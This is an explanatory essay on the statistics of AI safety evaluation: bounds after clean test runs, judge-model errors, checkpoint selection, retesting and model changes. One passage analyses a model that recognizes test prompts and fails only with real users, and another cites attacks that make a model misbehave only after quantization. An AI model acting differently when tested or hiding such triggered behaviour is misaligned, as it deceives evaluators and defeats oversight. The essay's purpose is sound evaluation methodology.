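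Ye compared the interval widths with those of two other methods, the two-stage band and AMARI. The two-stage band also has a proven guarantee for fixed problems. AMARI, from earlier work by Ignatiadis and Wager, is approximate and covers one quantity at a time. The table gives the median ratio of widths in simulations, where a value below 1 means Ye's intervals were narrower.

| Runs per problem | Compared with the two-stage band | Compared with AMARI |
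|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Before running these comparisons, Ye decided to call the new method narrower only if the ratio was at most 0.90 at both 128 and 512 runs. The method met this standard against the two-stage band but not against AMARI. On stored answers from real models, Ye's intervals were wider than AMARI's by 41% at 32 runs and 29% at 128. The reason to use the method is therefore its guarantee rather than its precision. It also offers little to a small suite, since the intervals for one quantity were 32 to 39 percentage points wide with 30 problems.

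Ye also shows that no method can use repeated runs to put a useful upper bound on the share of prompts that could ever fail, because a prompt that produced no failures in 50 runs may still fail once in 10,000.

Using one interval for both the suite and the pool gives the wrong width for each. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who ran repeated tests of code generation and found that the interval from all runs combined was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. When Ye extended the new method to new problems, its intervals were about twice as wide as AMARI's.

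### Hand-picked suites and the rate in use

The pool rate is defined only if a pool of prompts exists, and Miller's formulas assume that the test prompts were drawn from it at random. When experts write 50 prompts that seem important to them, the prompts aren't a random sample, and no list exists of the prompts they could have written. The 5.8% bound still applies to the suite rate if the model's responses are independent. Extending it to other prompts requires an argument that these 50 are typical of them, which can't be derived from the binomial formula.

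The failure rate on the suite may be well above the rate in use if the experts chose the requests most likely to cause failures, or well below it if the developer trained the model on the same published prompts.

Even a random sample from a well-defined pool doesn't directly give the failure rate in use. If no kind of prompt is more than three times as common among users' requests as in the pool, the rate in use is at most three times the pool rate, and the bound rises from 5.8% to 17.4%. If 10% of requests are of a kind that the pool lacks, such as long conversations or an untested language, the checkpoint could fail on all of them. The bound is then 0.9 × 5.8% + 10%, or 15.2%, and testing more prompts from the same pool would never bring this bound below 10%.

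A model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes a similar problem. Suppose a checkpoint recognizes a share r of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but otherwise fails as often as it would with a real user. The failure rate in the test is then (1 − r) times the rate in use, so the bound has to be divided by 1 − r:

| Share of test prompts recognized | Bound on the rate in use after 50 clean prompts |
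|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | No bound below 100% |

These figures assume that recognition is unrelated to which prompts would cause a failure. The main difficulty is that r is unknown, and evaluators can't estimate it from a clean run, because a safe checkpoint and one that recognizes every test give the same results. Evaluators can reduce r by making the prompts and settings resemble real use, but not by adding more recognizable prompts.

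### When the grader misses failures

All the calculations so far also assume that the grader is right. In practice the count is of judged failures, and a bound computed from it applies to the judged failure rate. Let t be the share of true failures that the judge catches and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the two rates by

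judged rate = f + (t − f) × true rate.

If a judge catches a share t = 70% of failures and raises no false alarms, a judged rate of 5.8% corresponds to a true rate of 5.8%/0.7, or 8.3%. If it catches half, the true rate could be 11.6%. False alarms lower the true rate that a given judged rate corresponds to. With t = 70% and a false-alarm rate f = 2%, the same judged rate corresponds to a true rate of 5.6%. An evaluator who doesn't know f can therefore safely assume it is zero when computing an upper bound, but has no equally safe assumption for t.

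Measuring the catch rate t requires responses that are known to be failures, and a clean run provides none. Suppose the evaluator collects ten failures from other checkpoints and the judge catches seven. The true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 35%. If the evaluator divides the 5% allowance for error equally between the catch rate and the judged failure rate, the bound after 50 clean prompts rises to 20.5%. If the judge instead catches 70 of 100 known failures, the bound is about 12%. Both bounds assume that the new checkpoint's failures are as easy to spot as the old ones.

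The choice of judge can change the measured failure rate. Larsen had two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. They gave the same label 89% of the time, but Llama marked 5.6% of responses as full compliance and Claude marked 8.3%. Both judges gave that label to 1,417 responses, about half of the 2,915 that Claude marked. The Claude judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. One model, run at temperature 0, gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of those prompts.

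Feng and colleagues use their formula to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small sample to estimate t and f, and the judge labels a much larger one. The test converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in t and f. Feng and colleagues call their control of false certifications a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of human-labeled failures. If a checkpoint fails 1% of the time, 100 human labels contain one failure on average, but 37% of the time they contain none, and t can't be estimated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

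They also derive a condition for when adding the judge improves on using the human labels alone in large samples. If the limit is 6%, the true failure rate is 1% and the judge raises no false alarms, their formula requires the judge to catch more than 97% of failures before their test is more likely to certify the model than a test on the human labels alone. A judge that catches 70% would make certification less likely.

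### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average without estimating t and f separately. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) explain the method and present GLIDE, a software library for it from the consultancy Emerton Data. The basic estimate takes three steps:

1. Compute the judge's average failure rate on a large set of responses without human labels.
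2. On a small random sample with both kinds of label, average the difference between the human label and the judge's label.
3. Add this difference to the judge's average.

If the judge flags too many responses, the difference is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the differences more variable and the interval wider. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, so an uninformative judge has little influence.

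The GLIDE study tested this on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labeled as safe or risky. The experts considered 52.5% of them risky, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5%, a bias of 13 percentage points. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Martinon and colleagues kept the expert labels for 100 conversations and hid the rest. These are the results for 90% intervals:

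| Method | Average width (points) | Coverage | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 16.4 | Close to 90% | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 | Close to 90% | 143 |
| PPI++ with extra labels where the judge is unsure | 13.5 | Close to 90% | 148 |
| PPI++ within each of five application areas | 13.1 | Close to 90% | 157 |
| Judge only | 6.6 | Far below 90% | None |

The judge-only intervals were the narrowest but nearly useless, because they were centered on the wrong value. The corrected intervals were valid and 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. That reduction is modest, though worthwhile if each label takes an expert an hour. About half of the cases in this benchmark are risky, which makes it a much easier case than safety suites with rare failures.

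Suppose a judge passes 1,000 responses, and people check a random 50 of them and find no failures. The judge's average failure rate is zero, and so is every difference between its labels and the human labels, so the corrected estimate and its standard error are both zero. The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals therefore shrink to a single point, as the Wald interval does. These results would be the same even if the judge had missed every failure among the 1,000 responses. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses only the 50 human labels, and it is still 5.8%. To get a tighter bound from the judge's labels, the evaluator needs evidence about what share of failures the judge catches. If it is known to catch at least 70%, its 1,000 passes on different prompts give a bound of 0.43%.

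Martinon and colleagues advise using the normal-approximation versions only with at least 50 human labels, and at least 50 per group if the analysis is split. With fewer labels, they recommend a bootstrap version. Arawjo applies the evalstats minimum of 15 to human labels too, citing Eyre and Madras's finding that prediction-powered inference with very few labels can do worse than ignoring the judge. Meeting either minimum does not make the method suitable for a clean result.

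Arawjo also warns that the people labeling responses must receive a random sample. If they check only the responses that look suspicious, the average difference describes only those responses. GLIDE can select more of the cases where the judge is unsure for labeling, because it sets each case's chance of selection and corrects for it in the analysis.

Arawjo gives a rule of thumb for deciding whether to use a judge, based on the squared correlation between human and judge scores. The judge is worth using if this value is 0.4 or more, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is as informative as about one and a half labels would be without the judge. On R-Judge the squared correlation was about 0.35. The formula behind the rule predicts an effective sample of 140 labels at that value, close to the 143 that Martinon and colleagues measured.

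A judge's scores still need correction when it agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons between systems, raw judge scores on rating scales produced the most false positives when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass/fail labels, higher agreement reduced the false positives but didn't eliminate them. Simple percentage agreement is especially misleading when failures are rare. If a checkpoint fails on 2% of prompts, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time and catches no failures. On a suite of only 50 prompts, people can read every response, which avoids the judge's errors, though people can still make their own.

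## Bounds for a selected, retested or modified checkpoint

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee, including the 5.8% upper bound after 50 clean prompts, applies to one checkpoint that the developer chose before the test and tested once. Developers seldom work this way. They train several checkpoints and keep the best one, retest after a bad result, rerun the same prompts after a fix, and change the model after it has passed.

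### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints that all fail on 6% of prompts, tests each on its own 50 prompts, and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Each checkpoint has a 4.5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.045)^20 = 60%.

If any of the twenty checkpoints has no failures, the developer keeps it and reports a bound of 5.8%, which is too low. Coverage is still 95.5% for any checkpoint named in advance, but only about 40% for the one the developer keeps. Publishing all twenty results wouldn't change this, so this problem differs from reporting only passes.

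Applied to twenty checkpoints instead of categories, the Bonferroni correction gives each bound a 0.25% chance of being wrong, so the bound after a clean run is 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3%. With 95% confidence all twenty bounds are right at once, so the bound for the chosen checkpoint is right too, however the developer chose it. The cost rises slowly with the number of checkpoints:

| Checkpoints tested | Bound after 50 clean prompts | Clean prompts per checkpoint for a 5.8% bound |
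|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 50 |
| 5 | 8.8% | 77 |
| 20 | 11.3% | 100 |
| 100 | 14.1% | 127 |

The correction also holds if all the checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, though it may then be stricter than necessary. For example, if twenty checkpoints fail on exactly the same prompts, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a wrong bound stays at 4.5%.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses this correction with one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds to choose among seven rules for comparing model answers. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on clinical decisions, divides the allowance among both policies and patient groups. A developer may then use the same safety data to pick any policy that passes, provided the list of policies was final before anyone looked at the results. If each of the twenty checkpoints were tested on ten categories of 50 prompts, the same approach would need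 200 bounds, and the upper bound for a category with no failures would be 15.3%.

Step-down corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's version tests the most convincing result at the full Bonferroni level and, if it passes, tests the next one at a slightly easier level. In *StepCOPS* (2026), a step-down method certified 3.4 more language-model policies per trial than Bonferroni did from the same 24 proposals, and all its certificates were valid in 96.0% of trials. Step-down corrections help a developer who wants to certify several checkpoints against one fixed limit, but Holm's version doesn't make it easier to certify the single best checkpoint, which still has to pass at 0.25%.

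### How much coverage selection costs

*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) measured the effect of choosing the best of 20 "challenge policies" rather than checkpoints. A challenge policy is a procedure that tries to build a better version of a network to show that the original is badly trained. The test used a 95% lower bound on how often a policy detects a badly trained network. The bound was correct 95.3% of the time for a policy fixed in advance, but only 40.5% of the time for the best of 20 policies chosen on the same data. A Bonferroni correction raised the latter figure to 98.1%.

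Those figures are close to the ones for twenty checkpoints because the arithmetic is similar. If twenty independent bounds are each right 95.3% of the time, all twenty are right only 38% of the time. Yeganegi and colleagues chose the least favorable conditions for their test, so the result shows how badly selection can affect the bounds but gives little evidence of how badly it usually does.

*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a simulation with nineteen candidate rules. Choosing a rule and evaluating it on the same data lowered coverage by two percentage points compared with evaluating it on separate data.

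The loss of coverage depends on how much the candidates really differ. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value 88.8% of the time when one candidate was far better than the rest, and 0.85% of the time when none was better. If the candidates are equally good, the winner is just the luckiest. Late checkpoints from one training run may be almost equally good, and a 50-prompt suite can hardly distinguish them.

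### Covering the checkpoint that won

The Bonferroni guarantee is simultaneous, and it averages over all possible selection outcomes. A selection-conditional guarantee counts only the repetitions in which the same checkpoint wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a clinical trial. Someone asking how well drug A works after it has won needs the conditional guarantee, but an average over possible winners may be enough for someone asking about the winning treatment, whichever drug it is.

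In Neufeld and colleagues' simulation, Bonferroni intervals contained the true value for only 81% of inferior winners, and ordinary 90% intervals never did. On a safety suite, whenever a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 12% wins with no failures, its Bonferroni upper bound is 11.3%, which is below the true rate.

A bound with conditional coverage has to allow for the fact that only low counts can win. Suppose a checkpoint wins only if it has fewer failures than every other, and the runner-up has c failures. The winner must then have c − 1 or fewer. For a clean winner, the conditional bound is the value of p at which

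P(X = 0 | X ≤ c − 1) = 0.05.

| Failures of the runner-up | Conditional 95% bound for a clean winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 27.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 6.2% |

The bound is 100% for the same reason as when developers publish only clean runs. If the runner-up has five failures, selection hardly changes the bound. In the example with twenty checkpoints at 6%, when one checkpoint is clean, at least one of the other nineteen has zero or one failure 98% of the time. The clean checkpoint then either ties with the runner-up or gets a bound of 100%.

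Conditional intervals have the same weakness when results are normally distributed. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that standard conditional intervals have infinite expected length in this case. The paper's own method, the zoom correction, gives up conditional coverage and reduces the extra width needed for simultaneous coverage. It divides the error allowance mainly among candidates close enough to the top to have won by luck. When one candidate is far ahead, the interval shrinks toward the uncorrected one, and when all are equal, it is as wide as a full simultaneous interval. A developer whose other nineteen checkpoints fail on a fifth of all prompts would need almost no correction, but most developers choose a release candidate from checkpoints with closer results.

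Bakshi and colleagues instead keep conditional coverage and make the selection slightly random. Candidates with better scores are more likely to be selected, but the best-scoring one isn't always chosen, so the selection leaves some of the information in the data unused. In their example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The zoom intervals were also longer than theirs and lacked conditional coverage. The method relies on approximately normal statistics, so it doesn't suit counts of zero or one.

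Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* why Bonferroni-type corrections can be inefficient. These corrections keep the interval centered on the winner's result, which is biased, and widen the interval enough to compensate. In the paper's examples, even the narrowest possible interval of this kind could be wider than one that adjusted for the selection directly.

Sample splitting avoids the problem by using separate data for choosing and for testing. With 50 prompts per checkpoint, the developer could choose on 25 and compute the bound from the other 25. If the chosen checkpoint has no failures on the second 25, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. This is exactly the Bonferroni bound for twenty checkpoints on all 50 prompts, because 0.05/20 equals 0.05². The split bound also has 95% coverage for whichever checkpoint is chosen, but 25 prompts are a poorer basis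 for choosing than 50.

A confirmation test is better if the developer can write more prompts. Testing twenty checkpoints on 50 prompts each and then running only the selected one on 50 new prompts takes 1,050 trials. If the second test has no failures, it gives the selected checkpoint an ordinary 5.8% bound. Getting the same bound with a Bonferroni correction would take 2,000 trials. In the example where every checkpoint has a failure rate of 6%, the second test would find at least one failure in the selected checkpoint 95.5% of the time.

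### Retesting until the result is clean

A developer whose checkpoint fails the confirmation test may be tempted to repeat it. Suppose the developer tests a checkpoint with a 6% failure rate on 50 new prompts and repeats the test until an attempt has no failures, up to five attempts in total. The chance that at least one attempt has no failures is 1 − 0.955^5, or about 21%, so coverage falls from 95.5% to 79%. With up to twenty attempts it falls to 40%, as it did with twenty checkpoints.

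The reported result leaves out the evidence from the discarded tests. If the first two attempts had two and three failures and the third had none, the checkpoint failed on 5 of 150 prompts. In a test planned with 150 prompts, the bound for this result would be 6.9%, compared with 5.8% for the third attempt alone.

A developer who wants the option of retesting can divide the error allowance among the attempts in advance. Allowing 1% for each of five attempts gives a bound of 8.8% for any clean attempt. If there is no maximum number of attempts, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each later one, which gives bounds of 7.1% for a clean first attempt, 8.4% for a second and 9.7% for a third.

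Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of a wrongful pass less than restarting it does, because the earlier failures still count. With a 6% limit on the failure rate and up to two extensions, from 49 prompts to 78 and then 103, a checkpoint with a true failure rate of exactly 6% passes 9.1% of the time.

### Bounds that allow continuous monitoring

An evaluator may want to check the results after every prompt and stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence for this purpose. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the stated confidence is the confidence that all of them are correct simultaneously. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point and for any reason.

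A simple construction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the n-th look a share of the total allowance δ,

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

and these shares add up to δ over infinitely many looks. Its margin is √(ln(2/δ_n)/2n), a version of Hoeffding's inequality. After 50 clean prompts the upper limit is 34.7%, about twice the 17% that the inequality gives for a single planned look.

Betting gives much better results. For every candidate failure rate, the evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each prompt's outcome at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. If it is correct, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. So the evaluator can permanently discard any candidate whose $1 reaches $20.

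The bound depends on how the evaluator bets. Someone who stakes everything on a pass every time has 1/(1 − p)^n dollars after n clean prompts. This reaches $20 exactly when the Clopper–Pearson procedure would discard p, so after 50 clean prompts the bound is again 5.8%. Watching a run that has been clean from the start therefore costs nothing. The first failure, however, takes the whole stake, and the bound can never improve after that. A more careful bettor also places money on strategies suited to other failure rates:

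| Method | Bound after 50 clean prompts | Bound if only the first of 50 prompts fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 50 prompts planned | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Everything on passes | 5.8% | 100% |
| Half on passes, half spread evenly over all failure rates | 7.1% | 18.2% |
| Everything spread evenly over all failure rates | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| Hoeffding-based sequence | 34.7% | 36.7% |

The half-and-half bet is a reasonable choice for a developer who expects no failures, since it adds only 1.3 percentage points to the bound if there are none. It still gives a usable bound after an early failure, though one twice as high as a planned test would give.

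Monitoring also requires the prompts to arrive in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that the evaluation framework Inspect can shuffle a suite but doesn't by default. If the prompts are sorted by category, a test that stops early may cover only the first few categories. Changing the model during the test, or choosing each prompt based on earlier answers, can also invalidate a stopping rule.

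### Reusing one suite during development

Developers often rerun the same suite after each fix. Suppose a checkpoint fails on 10% of a large pool of prompts and on 5 of the 50 in the suite. If further training fixes those five prompts and nothing else, the next run has no failures, but the failure rate on the pool is still almost 10%. The 95% upper bound for zero failures in 50 prompts is 5.8%, so the bound is wrong every time this happens. Real fixes usually help with similar prompts too, but the rerun doesn't measure how far the improvement extends beyond the suite.

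In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work by running them on deliberately ruined outputs. They repaired the faulty checks and ran them again on the same outputs. The repaired checks accepted none of the 209 ruined outputs, which gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of false acceptance. They then froze the checks and tested them on outputs ruined in new ways, and the checks accepted 23.3% of these.

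They conclude that the clean score showed the collection was exhausted. Part of the increase may also come from the new outputs being a different kind of test rather than a fresh sample of the old kind. The case concerns code that checks agents, not a safety-trained model, but the mistake in reading the 1.8% would be the same.

How much a rerun can mislead depends on what the developer learned from the earlier run. Suppose a checkpoint fails its first test, the developer builds a new one, and the new one is clean on the same 50 prompts. A Bonferroni correction can cover every checkpoint that the developer might have built in response to the first result:

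| What the developer learns from the first test | Checkpoints to correct for | Bound after a clean second test |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it wasn't clean | 2 | 7.1% |
| The number of failures | 51 | 12.9% |
| Which prompts failed | 2^50 | 53% |

If the developer learns only that the first test wasn't clean, there is one possible second checkpoint, because the developer would have stopped after a clean test. With a list of failed prompts, the second checkpoint could be any of about a thousand trillion. The 53% describes the worst case, where the developer exploits the list as fully as possible, but the counts don't rule that case out.

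An outside evaluator can therefore keep a small suite useful by withholding the prompts and reporting only whether the result was clean. The bound for up to five attempts on the same 50 prompts is then 8.8%, the same as for five attempts on new prompts. However, the developer learns nothing about what to fix and needs a separate set of prompts for that.

### When the model changes after the test

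Fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory) and a new system prompt all produce a system that the evaluator hasn't tested. If d is the share of prompts on which the change turns a pass into a failure or the reverse, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d.

The 5.8% bound limits only the old rate. Without evidence about d, it gives no bound on the new one.

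Testing the new version on the same 50 prompts, again with no failures, only loosely limits the difference between the two versions' failure rates. The usual comparison puts a 97.5% upper bound of 7.1% on each rate, so the rates could differ by up to 7.1 percentage points in either direction. Counting disagreements gives a slightly tighter bound. The two versions disagreed on none of the 50 prompts, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the disagreement rate d is 5.8%. Finding no failures in either test is therefore compatible with one version never failing and the other failing on one prompt in twenty.

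Recent measurements show changes of this size and larger. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data with all safety-related questions removed. They saved 150 checkpoints and tested them on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Fine-tuning made every model comply with substantially more requests.

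Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. That gap reflects both training and some randomness in the responses, and typical gaps were smaller. Still, a developer who repeats a training run with the same data and settings can't assume that the old safety result applies to the new model.

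The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same Canadian group, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Measured harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. It ended near its starting level in both 8-billion-parameter models and below it in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

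Some of the measured changes came from the judge model. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The results also depended on which benchmark and judge were used. Changing the tested model can therefore invalidate earlier evidence about the judge as well as the earlier count.

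Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), it raised the share of attacks that got past one guard model from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. The increase was 13.0 percentage points on AdvBench but 3.2 on HarmBench, so retesting on HarmBench alone would have shown a much smaller increase.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models at three levels of precision. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, and Meditron-7B's from 10.2% to 7.3%. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than any other model in the study, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the drop in refusals.

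*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) summarizes audits in which quantization made some models safer and others less safe, depending on the method. It also cites attacks that build a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. No test of such a model at full precision, however large, can bound its failure rate after quantization.

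The same weights can behave differently under different settings. Fraser and colleagues list the system prompt and the prompt template among the factors that earlier work found to affect safety scores. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures Qwen3 models separately with their "thinking" mode on and off, since users can switch between the two without changing the weights.

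These studies mostly used small open models, many of which already complied with a large share of harmful requests, so the percentages don't predict what would happen to a well-protected model with a failure rate near 1%. The studies do show that a developer can't assume d is negligible. Adding an allowance based on past changes is a poor substitute for testing. An allowance of 7.9 percentage points, the change in the guard model, would raise the bound from 5.8% to 13.7%, while testing the modified version on 50 new prompts without a failure would give it its own bound of 5.8%.

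### Guarantees for one checkpoint and guarantees on average

A company that tests each monthly version once, on new prompts, and publishes every bound doesn't need a correction for the number of versions. Each bound is right at least 95% of the time for its own version, so over twenty versions the company should expect at most one wrong bound. It needs the correction only if it wants to say that all twenty bounds are right, or if it picks a version because of its result.

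Statements about a group of checkpoints can look much stronger than statements about one. Suppose twenty checkpoints each pass 50 different prompts, so that the developer has 1,000 clean results:

| Claim | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate of the twenty | 0.30% |
| Failure rate of one checkpoint named before the tests | 5.8% |
| Highest of the twenty, if the developer planned to make a claim only when all were clean | 5.8% |
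| Any clean checkpoint, if the developer would also have made claims when others failed | 11.3% |

As with the categories of a suite, a low average failure rate can hide one bad checkpoint. If nineteen checkpoints never fail and one fails on 5% of prompts, the average failure rate is 0.25%. The robust empirical Bayes intervals of Armstrong and colleagues have the same limitation.

The bound that Yeganegi and colleagues use also applies to a population of checkpoints. It guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a challenge policy detects bad training at least a stated share of the time for most checkpoints, and the evaluator sets the proportion that counts as "most". The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining checkpoints or identify which ones they are.

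Some methods give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, the samples used to set up a procedure. Conformal prediction, a popular example, uses past cases to produce a set of possible outcomes that contains the next case's true outcome with a stated probability. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) criticizes control-systems papers that turned such guarantees into claims about one system's failure rate.

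Suppose a procedure predicts "pass" for the next prompt if a checkpoint passed all 50 prompts in a calibration set, and "pass or fail" otherwise. The theorem that Coppola and Mazo examine guarantees that in at least 95.5% of calibration sets, the prediction will be right for at least 94% of new prompts. If the checkpoint fails 10% of prompts, the procedure meets this standard in 99.5% of calibration sets, but always by predicting "pass or fail", which can't be wrong. In the other 0.5%, it predicts "pass" and is right for only 90% of new prompts.

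The theorem is correct, but it counts the empty prediction as a success. The 95.5% guarantee depends on including those cases, so a clean run does not justify 95.5% confidence in the "pass" prediction. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson, which bound the failure rate of the system under test. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee also averages over the sets of prompts the evaluator might have drawn, but it holds separately for every checkpoint, including the worst one the developer might have submitted.
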